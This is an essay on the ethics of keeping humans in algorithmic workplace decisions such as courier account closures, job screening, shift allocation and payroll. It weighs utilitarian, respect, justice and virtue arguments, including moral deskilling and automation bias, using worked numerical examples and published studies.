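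Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use one system that gives an applicant the same score at every employer, the chance is one in five. All ten would then reject 200 out of 1,000 good applicants, though the average number of wrongful rejections per applicant would be unchanged. A utilitarian would object only if concentrating the rejections on the same people did extra harm. Someone concerned with justice can object that those 200 people have lost access to a whole field of work for no good reason.

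One dispute in Mobley's case is how closely real hiring resembles this example. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but they use it for payroll and purchasing as well as hiring. Workday says most of its customers never used the feature that matches applicants' skills with job adverts. Since each employer sets up the tools differently, an applicant might do badly with one employer and well with another. The plaintiffs say the tools share common screening logic however they are set up. If they are right, a rejected applicant does not get a fresh chance by applying to another company that uses the tools.

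Human recruiters are not fully independent of one another either. If most of them distrust foreign-sounding names, firm after firm will reject the same people even without any software. Still, recruiters vary, and some will take a chance on an applicant others have turned down.

A recruiter who reads only the software's shortlist adds none of this variety for the applicants it left out. Creel and Hellman suggest introducing randomness, which employers could combine with human oversight. Each of the ten employers could ask a recruiter to read a random tenth of its rejected applications without seeing the scores. If the shared software had rejected a good applicant everywhere, there would then be a 65% chance that at least one recruiter read their application.

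## Judging what automation does to managers' skill and character

Asking recruiters to read rejected applications without seeing the scores helps only if they can still judge an application themselves. Recruiters who have spent years choosing from the software's shortlist may have lost that ability, and newer ones may never have developed it. The same could happen to the managers who approve account closures on the delivery platform.

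Virtue ethicists have two reasons to care how automation affects managers' skill and character. The first is that future decisions will be good only if some managers know how to make them. The second is that it is good in itself for people to be fair, honest and brave, so a firm that makes its managers less so does harm even if its decisions remain accurate. This second reason is close to Susienka's claim that people degrade themselves by outsourcing grave decisions.

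### A courier who is late after dark

Marek has delivered for the platform for six years. In the past three weeks, about a third of his evening deliveries have arrived late, with long delays between pickup and drop-off. Couriers who secretly carry a rival platform's orders show the same pattern, so the software flags him for fraud and recommends closing his account.

The manager who opens the file notices that the rider is late only after sunset, and that the trouble began the week the clocks went back. She phones him. He blames the traffic, but she has heard that excuse many times and his answer sounds rehearsed, so she asks how he finds riding at night. He admits that he can no longer see well in the dark and has been pushing his bike along the busier roads. He had told nobody because he feared losing the work.

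Marek is innocent of fraud, but the manager still has to decide what to do. If she excuses the delays, he will keep riding at night and may hurt himself or a pedestrian. If she closes his account, he loses his income for trying to be careful. She tells him that he cannot work after dark until he has had an eye test, and offers him lunchtime deliveries instead. She has to be honest about the danger without humiliating him, and fair to other couriers who want the lunchtime work. She may also need courage when her boss asks why she reversed a flag that looked so convincing.

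Aristotle thought practical wisdom coordinates qualities like these. Without it, a kind manager might let Marek keep riding at night, and an honest one might tell him bluntly that he is a danger and leave him without work.

A current AI model could also have noticed the sunsets, phoned Marek and suggested lunchtime work, and he might have found it easier to confess to a machine. The virtue argument therefore has to depend on what happens to the manager, and to a platform that relies on her, once she stops handling such cases, rather than on a person handling them better than software would.

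### Learning by deciding

On Aristotle's account, people become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first guided by someone who is already honest, and gradually learn whom to tell, when and how. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor applies this to soldiers whose weapons increasingly choose their own targets. In 2015 she extended the argument to social media and robots. She calls the danger moral deskilling, which Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

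On Vallor's account, acting well takes skill as well as good intentions. Managers acquire that skill by repeatedly making a certain kind of decision, learning from their mistakes and being corrected by more experienced colleagues. If software makes the decisions and managers only approve or veto them, they practise a much narrower skill, especially when they have many cases and little time for each. When managers eventually need to overrule the software, they won't have made enough of these decisions to do it well.

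Human approval may therefore erode the skill it depends on. The platform's first reviewers can draw on years of deciding cases themselves, but their successors will have only approved automated decisions. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly warned that operators who monitor an automated process lose the skills they need when it fails.

Utilitarians must also count this loss. The careful reviewer in the earlier calculation caught 60% of wrong flags and produced a gain of €660,000 a year. If years of approving flags lowered that rate to 40%, the gain would fall to €360,000. But Vallor also thinks the loss would be regrettable even if machines decided just as well as people, much as it would be sad if nobody could make beautiful objects by hand any more. A strict utilitarian could ignore this point unless the loss left someone worse off.

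Hovd (2023) objects in *Tools of war and virtue* that Vallor treats military virtue as a special kind that only war can teach. He discusses Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between advancing US soldiers and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson's family had valued integrity and opposed racism long before he went to war. Managers likewise bring fairness and honesty to work from the rest of their lives, so approving flags probably wouldn't turn them into bad people.

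Hovd's objection is less reassuring in Marek's case. A kind person who had never managed couriers might not have recognised a rehearsed excuse or known that lunchtime work was available. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause deskilling by changing what an institution can do. On the platform, a manager might see exactly what Marek needs but only be able to close the account or keep it open.

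### Managers who only announce decisions

In *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity*, Leicht-Deobald, Busch and colleagues (2019) argue that personnel algorithms shift the balance from personal integrity towards compliance, although firms need both. They define personal integrity as consistency between a person's convictions, words and actions. Compliance means following an organisation's rules because it monitors people and rewards or punishes them.

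One cause is that software that recommends an action also interprets the facts, which managers used to do by discussing them with one another. Managers may also trust the software too much, or follow it so that they can blame it if something goes wrong. Finally, a recommendation can make it seem that there is no alternative. This discourages moral imagination, the ability to find options that the existing rules don't offer, such as moving Marek to lunchtimes. Managers then risk becoming what the paper calls "mere decision-announcers".

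Suppose the manager believes Marek is innocent but tells him the system has found a breach of the terms of service. She has followed every rule, but what she said doesn't match what she believes. After a hundred such calls, she may stop forming opinions because that is easier than hiding them.

The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own on how often this happens. Its claim that algorithms cannot handle qualitative questions or look beyond their parameters was more convincing in 2019 than it is now. Integrity in this sense also isn't enough to make someone a good manager. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues accept that a manager can have personal integrity while holding objectionable convictions, so a consistently ruthless manager might count as having integrity.

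They also see a benefit in software that only describes what happened. A chart of Marek's late deliveries by time of day would have helped the manager see the pattern, and she would still have had to work out what it meant.

### When a score becomes the standard

Software may change managers' convictions even when managers still act on them. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021) draw on John Dewey rather than Aristotle. They distinguish judgement, which takes imagination and empathy and includes working out which values matter in a situation, from "reckoning", or calculating from data according to preset goals and rules.

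In their view, morality guides decisions, but decisions also shape morality, because people keep the ways of settling conflicts that seem to have worked. If firms settle more and more conflicts by reckoning, people may come to think that judgement was never more than reckoning. One of their examples is the fitness tracker, which can lead its owner to see health as a set of numbers. On the platform, "reliable" might once have described a courier whom customers and colleagues could count on. After some years of reading dashboards, managers may use it to mean a punctuality score above 95%, even though nobody decided that helping a confused customer should not count.

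In *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Den Hond and Moser argue that AI can change morality in this way even when its output is free of error and bias. Greater accuracy might even speed up the change, since managers would have fewer occasions to question the score.

The description of reckoning fits a punctuality score better than current AI models, but managers could absorb values from a model as easily as from a score. A more serious gap is that the mechanism explains why managers' values might change but doesn't show that they would get worse. A dispatcher who had always given his friends the best jobs might learn that he had been unfair by using software that assigns jobs consistently.

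In *Breaking the vicious cycle of algorithmic management*, Gal, Jensen and Stein (2020) argue directly from virtue ethics. They identify opacity, datafication and nudging as features of people analytics (the use of data about workers to guide decisions about them) that limit people's ability to develop virtue. On the platform, a manager who cannot find out why the software flagged Marek learns little from agreeing or disagreeing with it. If she sees only timings and ratings, she may not think to ask about his eyesight. And if the button for closing the account is larger and brighter than the other one, the design has steered her before she has thought about the case. Gal and colleagues suggest treating the software as a "fallible companion", creating new roles in the organisation and adopting different design principles.

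### What constant scoring rewards in workers

Gal and colleagues worry about workers' virtues as well as managers'. Suppose an elderly customer asks a courier to carry a heavy bag up to her fourth-floor kitchen, and he loses four minutes doing so. Another courier leaves the bag at the street door and gets a better score. If the score determines who gets the best shifts, the platform rewards couriers for being less considerate. It may also punish honesty, because a courier who reports that he spilled the soup creates a record of a failed delivery that he might have avoided by saying nothing.

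The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods helps describe what is lost. People can achieve the goods internal to an activity only by doing it well, unlike external goods such as money and status. Knowing a city well enough to deliver a meal hot is an internal good of courier work, while a bonus is an external one. García Ruiz and Rocchi (2026), in *Can Work Be Meaningful Under Algorithmic Management?*, use MacIntyre's ideas to examine what conditions keep work meaningful when algorithms manage it.

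Scores can also encourage good habits. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues describe how the delivery company UPS fitted its vans with sensors that record braking and turning, and used the data to help rate its drivers. Driving smoothly is part of doing the job well. Aristotle would not call a driver virtuous for driving smoothly only to improve a rating, but he thought people often acquire virtues by first doing the right thing under someone else's direction.

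Leicht-Deobald and colleagues cite a 2017 case study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson in which Uber drivers felt less autonomous under algorithmic management and began to resist and manipulate its decisions. This shows a change in behaviour rather than character, since a driver who tricks the app may be honest with passengers. A human boss with a stopwatch could produce the same behaviour. Putting a manager in charge of workers' scores helps only if she can find out what the system missed, such as four minutes spent on the stairs, and correct the rating.

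Pope Leo XIV expresses a related concern in religious terms in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He objects to reducing people to a means of achieving results and writes that their value does not depend on what they produce (quoted in Business Today, *Pope Leo XIV warns AI could deepen inequality, erase human dignity*). He welcomes technology that relieves people of arduous or dangerous tasks but wants to preserve "the irreplaceable role of the individual" (TheWrap, *Pope Leo Sounds Alarm on AI*). He also warns that mass unemployment would leave many people without responsibility or daily tasks (Common Dreams, *In First Encyclical, Pope Leo Warns Against Unrestrained AI*). These passages support the concern about workers but do not address what happens to managers who leave decisions to software.

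### Evidence that people lose skills

Vallor says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question and depends on how people use it. The *TWCF Project Description*, an outline of research at the Australian National University, likewise treats it as an open question whether automating moral decisions reduces moral skill.

The evidence about managers is thin. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues quote a recruiting executive at Xerox Services, who said in 2013 that some hiring managers "don't even want to interview anymore" because they would rather rely on the software's scores. These managers were giving up practice at interviewing, but nobody measured whether they became worse at choosing staff.

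A closer study, *The Computer Says No!* (Wihlborg and colleagues, 2016), looked at Swedish officials who decided on applications for government benefits. It found that officials who used an automated system increasingly saw themselves as mediators between the system and the applicant, although they were still formally responsible for the decision. Some said the system's proposals were beyond doubt because it took account of all the information entered. This role closely resembles the decision-announcer that Leicht-Deobald and colleagues describe. But the case study examined how officials saw their role and did not test their judgement.

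The best recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or patients may explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from deciding whether someone deserves to lose their job.

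Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI for office and other knowledge work. Participants reported thinking less critically about a task if they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically if they had more confidence in themselves. They described their own effort only once, so the survey cannot show that anyone lost a skill.

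There is also some evidence that AI makes people's judgements more alike. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that people working with AI performed better individually but contributed less knowledge of their own. In their simulations, groups that used AI did worse than groups that did not. If managers respond to AI in the same way, a platform could improve each manager's decisions while removing the differences of opinion that would have exposed a shared mistake.

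Managers who rely on software will plausibly get worse at noticing things, such as a pattern in an employee's lateness. It is much less certain that they will become less fair or honest, because people also practise those virtues outside work. An employer could test whether managers are getting worse at noticing things by giving them old cases every year without the software's scores and comparing their answers with what thorough investigations had found.

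### Who pays for a manager's practice

Even if practice preserves managers' skill, it may harm couriers. Suppose a trainee deciding alone would wrongly close three accounts in every 100 cases, and the software would wrongly close two. Over 250 practice cases a year, two or three more couriers would lose their work so that managers could learn. Kant's rule against using people merely as a means seems to forbid this.

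Hospitals face the same problem with trainee surgeons, so they have an experienced surgeon stand by. The platform could have a trainee manager write down her decision, compare it with the software's proposal and take any disagreement to a senior colleague before the platform took any action affecting the courier. She would still be practising, and the couriers would gain a second opinion. The platform can reasonably provide the staff time this would take.

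A harder problem is that managers may learn very little from making decisions. On Vallor's account, managers need feedback to learn, but a manager seldom finds out whether a courier she dismissed was innocent. The managers who overruled their firms' hiring test had presumably hired people before, yet they tended to choose staff who left sooner. Practice without feedback can make people more confident but no wiser. Old cases with known outcomes would provide feedback, but Vallor doubts that simulations carry enough moral weight to produce real virtue, so managers probably need some live cases too.

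Defenders of automation can also reply that it gives managers time for better work, but it does so only if the employer leaves them some of the time it saves. Suppose ten managers each spend 15 hours a week drawing up rosters, and software takes this over. If the platform keeps all ten, each has 15 more hours to talk to couriers and train new staff, and may become a better manager. But the 150 hours saved equal four full-time jobs. If the platform cuts those jobs, the remaining managers have no more time than before and more couriers to look after.

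Many managers also lack these virtues to begin with. The taxi dispatchers who demanded bribes made decisions every day, and the practice made them better at extracting money. Aristotle pointed out that people become bad builders by building badly. The virtue argument therefore does not support leaving such managers in charge and hoping that they improve. Vallor suggests limiting automated warfare to situations where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, while keeping opportunities for practice elsewhere. By that standard, automating taxi dispatch was a good idea, though managers could still decide what to do about a driver whose work had suddenly got worse.

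### Work that keeps judgement in use

A virtue ethicist would say that managers should normally read the file and record their own judgment before they see the software's score or proposal. Otherwise they only practise agreeing or disagreeing with the software's conclusion. In an experiment on choosing job applicants, Langer and colleagues found that people who received the software's advice after considering the information themselves became more confident in their ability and were more satisfied with their decisions (*Changing the means of managerial work*, 2021). Greater confidence doesn't prove greater skill, but managers with no confidence in their own ability are unlikely to overrule the software.

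AI could support this practice instead of replacing it. Haselager and colleagues (2023) propose "reflection machines", which challenge the user's reasoning with facts or counterarguments instead of recommending a decision. Such a system might have asked the manager why Marek was late only after dark. But a manager who always waited for its questions might stop asking her own. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider the same risk for machines that give moral advice, and when that advice can make people better.

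Managers should also handle ordinary cases, although a utilitarian would have them read only the 200 flags that the software was unsure about, because most of the errors are there. Someone who sees only doubtful cases may forget what a plain theft or an honest mistake looks like, and have nothing to compare the strange ones with. To avoid this, managers need to decide only some cases without help. If the platform gave them one flag each working day to decide from scratch, chosen at random from the four that arrive, they would handle about 250 a year, or 50 each with five managers. They also need routine work that involves no accusation, such as settling a dispute over shifts or noticing that a new courier is struggling.

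Finally, the manager who makes the decision should tell the worker about it herself. Respect for the worker already requires her to sign the explanation and be willing to talk to him. Telling him herself also teaches her what a closure does to someone's life, which she would not learn from a dashboard. The worker has no duty to help her develop her character, so he is entitled to a letter if he prefers one, though she should still write it herself.

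## Choosing which decisions keep a human, and in what role

Managers can study files unaided, sign explanations and phone couriers themselves for only a small share of the decisions that software now makes, so an employer has to choose which decisions get their time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, calls for "selective human oversight" but does not specify when a person should step in or which cases should come first.

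The four ethical arguments suggest five questions. An employer or a works council (a body that employees elect to represent them) should ask them about one type of decision at a time, in this order:

1. How grave is the decision, and how easily can the employer undo it?
2. How often is the system wrong, and for whom?
3. Does the decision judge someone's conduct, or only apply an agreed rule?
4. Can the worker contest it in time?
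5. What skill will managers lose if none of them makes this decision?

### What the answers point to

How serious a decision is comes first because it determines how much error an employer can accept and how soon a person has to act. Canada's federal government uses a similar test for automated decisions about the public. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, sorts systems into four levels by how serious and lasting their effects are. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the higher ones.

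An employer should judge reversibility from the worker's position. A platform can reopen a worker's account in a minute, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened while the account was closed. If a decision threatens someone's livelihood, a person should make or approve it before it takes effect. A minor decision can take effect without prior review if someone can correct it quickly.

The employer can estimate the error rate from a random sample of cases, which helps in judging whether review would prevent more harm than it causes. Human approval suits errors that a reviewer can see in a single file, such as a misplaced door, while errors that fall mainly on one group require oversight of decisions in aggregate.

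To tell whether a decision requires judgement or only applies a rule, the employer can ask whether two fair-minded managers who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the result. Both would calculate €532 for 38 hours at €14, but they could disagree about whether four stolen meals justify dismissal. Questions like the dismissal call for a human decision. A rule counts as agreed only if workers or their representatives had a real say in it, so terms of service that a platform wrote alone do not qualify.

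Review on request is enough only if workers learn of the decision, understand the reason for it and can get an answer before the harm occurs. Even then, few appeals would not show that the decisions are right. *For me or against me?* (Chao and Choi, 2026) reports six experiments in which 2,794 participants imagined workplace disputes over a bonus or promotion. Participants who lost thought the decision fairer if an AI system had made it, and were less inclined to challenge it. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded them that AI often copies human biases. Workers may therefore accept a wrong decision because they assume a machine is impartial. If they cannot contest a serious decision in time, or probably won't, a person should check it before it takes effect.

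The answer about skill usually affects how many cases managers decide unaided. Little is lost if nobody adds up payslips by hand. But managers need practice at judging accusations, so the platform should leave some of these cases to them, even if the other answers would justify less human involvement.

### When not to automate

An employer should not automate a serious decision if it cannot find out how often the software is wrong, or if the software rarely receives the relevant facts. It should also leave a decision to managers if reviewing the software's proposal properly would take about as long as deciding without it. Suppose a manager needs 40 minutes to investigate a harassment complaint herself and 35 minutes to check a software proposal properly. She should decide without the software, because using it would save only five minutes and expose her to automation bias.

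Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer a more formal procedure, developed at the Santander bank's AI lab. A role must pass five gates before the firm automates it. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%, and four risks must each score below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1: losing know-how that people cannot write down, becoming less resilient when systems fail, having to reverse course because of regulation, and losing trust. A role that fails on benefit, know-how or resilience stays with people. If a role fails on regulation, software does the work under human supervision, and if it fails on trust, software assists while a person decides.

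Employers could borrow several features of the procedure. It lets moderate concerns add up, because a role that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate but fails a final check that requires a weighted average below 0.60. It also projects the scores up to five years ahead, so the firm knows when to reassess. Finally, it flags processes in which software does at least 80% of the work, measured by time, unless regulation requires a human at some step. A firm could easily reach that level by automating ratings, shifts and warnings one by one.

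However, the lab chose the weights itself, for financial services, and the scores measure risks to the organisation. A wrongful dismissal would count mainly through its effects on morale, reputation or regulation, so a firm that could dismiss people wrongly without harming itself might pass every gate.

### Four decisions worked through

Closing a flagged courier's account is a serious step that involves judging the courier's conduct. On the invented platform, 10% of flags are wrong, and a courier like Ines cannot wait months for an appeal. These facts favor having a human decide. Software can gather the evidence and clear couriers whose flags have an innocent explanation, but a manager should read the remaining files, and the couriers' replies, before closing any account permanently. The platform gets about four flags a day, so this workload is manageable. It also needs people to look for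 patterns across cases to find faults such as the misplaced door.

Screening job applications is different because there are so many of them. Reading 2,000 applications at ten minutes each takes about 333 hours, or nearly nine weeks of one recruiter's time. Some employers could spare that time to fill 20 vacancies, at under 17 hours per hire, but few would spend it on one. A rejection at this stage is also less serious than a dismissal, although a biased ranking can shut a whole group out of work.

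The employer should therefore use aggregate oversight for the ranking and human decision from the shortlist onwards. Suppose the software shortlists 100 of 2,000 applicants. A recruiter reads their applications and a random tenth of the other 1,900, without seeing any scores. This takes about 48 hours. If 10 of the 190 rejected applicants in her sample deserved an interview, then probably about 100 of all 1,900 did, which is as many people as the software shortlisted. In that case the employer should stop using the ranking. Someone should also compare shortlisting rates between groups across all 2,000 applications. An employer that cannot do these checks would do better to choose at random which applications to read.

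An employer should measure how long its reviewers spend reading instead of assuming that AI shortens the task. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

A warehouse with 200 workers, each on five shifts a week, has 1,000 shifts to allocate weekly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every case becomes rubber-stamping at high volume, so a manager's signature on each shift would add little. Software can instead apply rules on rest, notice and weekend work that workers' representatives have negotiated. This approach fits *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026), which concludes that such a right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity and that the law needs other ways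 to foster human agency.

Workers also need to be able to request a review and get an answer before the decision takes effect. If the roster comes out on Thursday for the following week, a person could answer objections by Friday evening. Because small decisions add up, a manager should also look into any case in which a worker's hours fall by a fifth over a month, whether or not the worker complains. Losing one eight-hour shift a week for 13 weeks at €14 an hour, for example, costs a worker €1,456. If a shift cut is based on a poor rating, a person should make the decision, because it involves judging the worker's conduct.

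For a payroll error, the right form of oversight depends on who owes whom. If software finds that it underpaid a night worker by €84 because it left out an agreed supplement, it should pay her at once and tell her why, since waiting for a signature would only delay her money. Someone should still check the total of all corrections before payday, because one faulty rule could affect every payslip. If the software finds that it overpaid her by €900, a person should discuss repayment with her before approving the deduction. Even if the sum is certain, taking it all from her next wage could leave her unable to pay rent. If the software suspects that she falsified her hours, the employer should treat the case like a courier's account closure.

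| | Account closure | Screening | Weekly shifts | Payroll error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Review flags where this prevents more harm than it causes | Test the ranking and sample the rejections | Improve the rules and look into large losses of hours | Pay what is missing at once |
| Respect | A person hears the courier, decides and explains | Be honest about the software; a person decides at the final stage | A person answers serious requests | Explain the change; discuss any deduction |
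| Justice | Compare groups and allow an independent appeal | Compare groups and give rejected applicants another chance | Give workers a say in the rules and share bad shifts fairly | Treat the same error the same way for everyone |
| Virtue | Managers judge ordinary cases before seeing the proposal | Recruiters read some applications without scores | Managers settle disputes and exceptions | Keep staff who can check a payslip |
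| Result | Human decision and aggregate oversight | Aggregate oversight, then human decision from the shortlist | Review on request and aggregate oversight | Automatic payment with aggregate oversight; human approval for deductions |

### Where the arguments agree and where they part

All four arguments support paying the night worker immediately and having a careful manager look at Ines's file. They differ more on how that manager should spend her week. A utilitarian would send her only the doubtful flags, while respect requires her to decide every case that may end in closure, including Daniel's. Virtue ethics adds ordinary cases for practice, and justice adds time to look for patterns across files.

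The platform can meet several of these demands at once by having software clear innocent couriers where it can, which leaves her more time for the other cases. The conflict between mercy and consistency is harder to remove. If she gives Daniel a month's suspension, she treats him better than a courier whose account she closed last year for the same thing. Writing down her reason lets later couriers rely on it, but doesn't help last year's courier unless she reopens his case.

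### A system more accurate than any manager

The conflict is sharpest when software is more accurate about dismissals than any available manager. Suppose 1,000 workers come under suspicion and half are guilty. The software wrongly dismisses 2% of the innocent and wrongly clears 2% of the guilty. The best managers, deciding without it, make each mistake 10% of the time. As before, a wrongful dismissal costs €15,000, keeping a guilty worker costs €4,000 and a review costs €60.

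| Who decides | Innocent workers dismissed | Guilty workers kept | Cost of mistakes and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 | 10 | €190,000 |
| Managers alone | 50 | 50 | €1,010,000 |
| Software can clear, but a manager must agree to dismiss | 1 | 59 | €281,000 |

A utilitarian who considered only these costs would let the software decide without human involvement. The Regulatory Review would treat the gap as at least a prima facie case against a right to a human decision.

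One way to settle the conflict is to always put respect first and have a person make every grave decision, however many more errors result. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, come close to this position for criminal justice. They argue that some judgements should stay human even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense", because judges who could themselves be judged can show mercy, which they think no machine can do. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means.

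In this example, 40 more innocent workers lose their jobs because of the veto. It would be hard to tell them that the employer kept the veto out of respect for them. Managers could avoid most of these mistakes by consulting the software, but if they always followed it, they would be deciding in name only. Susienka, who does not ask for an absolute veto, accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, provided people recognise what they are giving up and try to limit the damage.

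An employer could instead weigh respect against errors. Using managers alone costs €820,000 more than using software alone, or €820 per suspected worker, so the employer would keep managers only if a human decision were worth more than €820 to the average suspect. The employer can revise this choice as the evidence changes. But nobody knows how much a human decision is worth to a suspect, and an employer that pays for the reviews has a reason to set the figure low, so workers' representatives would be better placed to set it. Many deontologists would reject this approach because a duty gives workers little protection if it lapses when it becomes expensive.

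The remaining option is to let the software decide to keep a worker but require a person to make every decision to dismiss one. An innocent worker then loses their job only if the software and the manager both make a mistake. The figure of one wrongful dismissal assumes that these mistakes are independent. If the managers approved all ten of the software's wrong proposals, ten innocent workers would lose their jobs and the total cost would rise to €416,000.

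This rule also lets 49 more guilty workers keep their jobs than software alone would. That may be tolerable when the offence is stealing meals, but if each of the 49 were a dangerous driver who caused €100,000 of harm, the extra harm would be €4.9 million. When the work is dangerous, a manager should therefore need strong evidence to reinstate someone the software has suspended.

In *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, Henderson (2019) makes a related distinction for criminal trials. He thinks software could fully replace defence lawyers, but that prosecutors may need to be human because hardly anyone can review their decisions to drop a case. Software that clears couriers would have a similar power, since a customer whose dinner disappeared cannot appeal. The platform should therefore also investigate a sample of the couriers the software clears.

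For most dismissals, the best of the three options is to let software clear workers but require a person to dismiss them. It costs far less than the veto and gives every dismissed worker a human decision without anyone first having to decide how much that decision is worth. Susienka doubts that the power to override the software is enough, so the manager has to reach her own decision. She can still accept the software's findings of fact unless she can identify information it lacked, and use her judgement mainly on the penalty. She should then clear fewer guilty workers by mistake, though she may still choose to keep some out of leniency.

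### Adverse and favourable decisions

This rule assumes that human involvement matters more when a decision goes against someone. There are good moral reasons to think so, since an adverse decision can take away an income or carry an accusation, while someone who gets good news seldom needs a justification. Canada's directive makes a similar distinction by requiring some systems to give an individual explanation to anyone they deny a benefit or service.

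People's reactions suggest almost the opposite. In Bankins and colleagues' experiment, participants who received good news rated how respectfully they had been treated at 3.88 out of 5 when a manager decided and 3.29 when AI did. For bad news, the ratings were 3.06 and 2.92, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in ten studies of consumers, who reacted less positively to being accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but reacted more similarly to rejection by either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?* reports that most managers had expected the reverse. People may enjoy success more when someone has noticed their merits, and take a rejection less personally when it comes from a machine.

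These reactions do not justify automating bad news. Participants in Bankins and colleagues' study still rated an adverse decision as more dehumanising when AI made it (3.62) than when a manager did (3.05). An employer could also exploit the effect Chao and Choi found by having software deliver unpopular decisions to reduce complaints.

In hiring, favourable and unfavourable decisions are largely inseparable. Software that shortlists 100 of 2,000 applicants also rejects 1,900, so an employer cannot let it make only the favourable decisions. The same is true of promotions, popular shifts and bonuses from a fixed budget, but paying the night worker her missing €84 takes nothing from a colleague.

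An employer can preserve part of the distinction by adding interview places. A recruiter could choose 100 people to interview, and the software could add 20 she passed over. This requires 20 more interviews and removes nobody from her list. But there are still only 20 jobs, so someone the software added may take a job that another applicant would have got.

The case for a human in hiring therefore has to rest on something else. Bhargava and Assadi argue in *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* that interviews matter even if algorithms predict performance better, because choosing whom to work with is valuable in itself. This is a good reason for managers to make the final choice. But the benefit goes mainly to the people choosing, so the argument does not show that the employer owes each rejected applicant a human decision.

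Letting applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer doesn't fully solve the problem either. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* points out that applicants pick the method they expect to make them look stronger, so their choice gives the employer information about them. If people with weaker test results tended to ask for a human, the employer might mark down everyone who did. An employer that offers the choice should hide each applicant's decision from whoever compares the applicants afterwards.

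## Setting up human review and testing whether it works

The most serious practical objection to human oversight is that reviewers often approve whatever the software proposes, so an employer can choose the right decisions for review and still gain nothing. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. How much this protects applicants depends on whether reviewers disagree with the software when it is wrong.

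### Why reviewers approve what the software proposes

Nine out of ten flags on the invented delivery platform are correct, so a manager who approves every closure unread is right 90% of the time. She rarely finds out about her mistakes, because a courier who has lost his account has no easy way to reach her. The longer she does the job, the more reliable the software seems and the more pointless it feels to check it. Even a conscientious manager can develop automation bias this way.

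It also affects experts who do look at the evidence. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. A suggestion can change what people notice. Someone who reads "probable theft" before opening Ines's file may treat each of the three complaints as confirmation and overlook that they all came from the same building.

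Time pressure makes managers more likely to agree with the software without checking its decisions. A manager may need more than an hour to investigate a file but only a second to approve it, so agreeing is the easiest way to meet a daily target. An employer that bought the software to save managers' time may be reluctant to give them time to check it.

Some reviewers also lack the information they need to disagree. If the screen shows only a fraud score and the signals behind it, the manager can do little except weigh the same signals again. She won't discover that the map is wrong if the screen plots Ines's location trace on that same map.

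Finally, reviewers may fear blame. The EDPS points out that people hesitate to override a system because it may later turn out to have been right. If the manager clears a courier who steals again, she is on record as having overruled a correct flag, whereas if she approves closing an innocent courier's account, she did what the system proposed and probably nobody will notice. She may therefore want to be almost certain that a flag is wrong before she overrules it. On the figures assumed earlier, she should be much more willing to overrule it, because keeping the account open does less harm on average whenever the chance that the flag is wrong exceeds about 21%.

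### Experiments with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what people do when an AI's hiring recommendations favour one race. They recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to choose candidates for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian, whose names and club memberships signalled their race. The researchers added an unqualified fifth candidate, partly to disguise the purpose of the experiment, and discarded the 15% of trials in which someone chose him. In the remaining trials, participants had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

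For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations picked more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the simulated AI had a moderate bias copied from real AI models, favouring white candidates 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices substantially when the AI favoured non-white candidates.

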